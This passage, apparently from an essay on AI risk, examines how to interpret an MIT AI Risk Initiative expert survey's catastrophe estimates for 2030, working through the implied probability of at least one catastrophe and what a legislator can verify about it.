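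How alarming the result is depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes harm to something intangible on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. A single severe hurricane can do $100 billion in damage. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

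1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks surely overlap, so the true implied figure is lower. Still, the calculation suggests either that the experts expect something on this scale quite soon or that many of them gave high numbers too readily.

The legislator can check the study's definitions and compare the experts' answers with and without extra precautions. By 2030 she can also check some of the outcomes, an advantage over a forecast for 2100. She has to trust the researchers' choice of experts, and she can't tell how much of the 10% refers to deaths. An AI-assisted cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage in 2029 would count as a catastrophe by the study's definition, but it wouldn't show whether the experts had been right to worry about a million deaths. The researchers also call a 10% risk over five years "intolerable" under most established standards, but how much risk to tolerate is a policy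 question for her and her colleagues.
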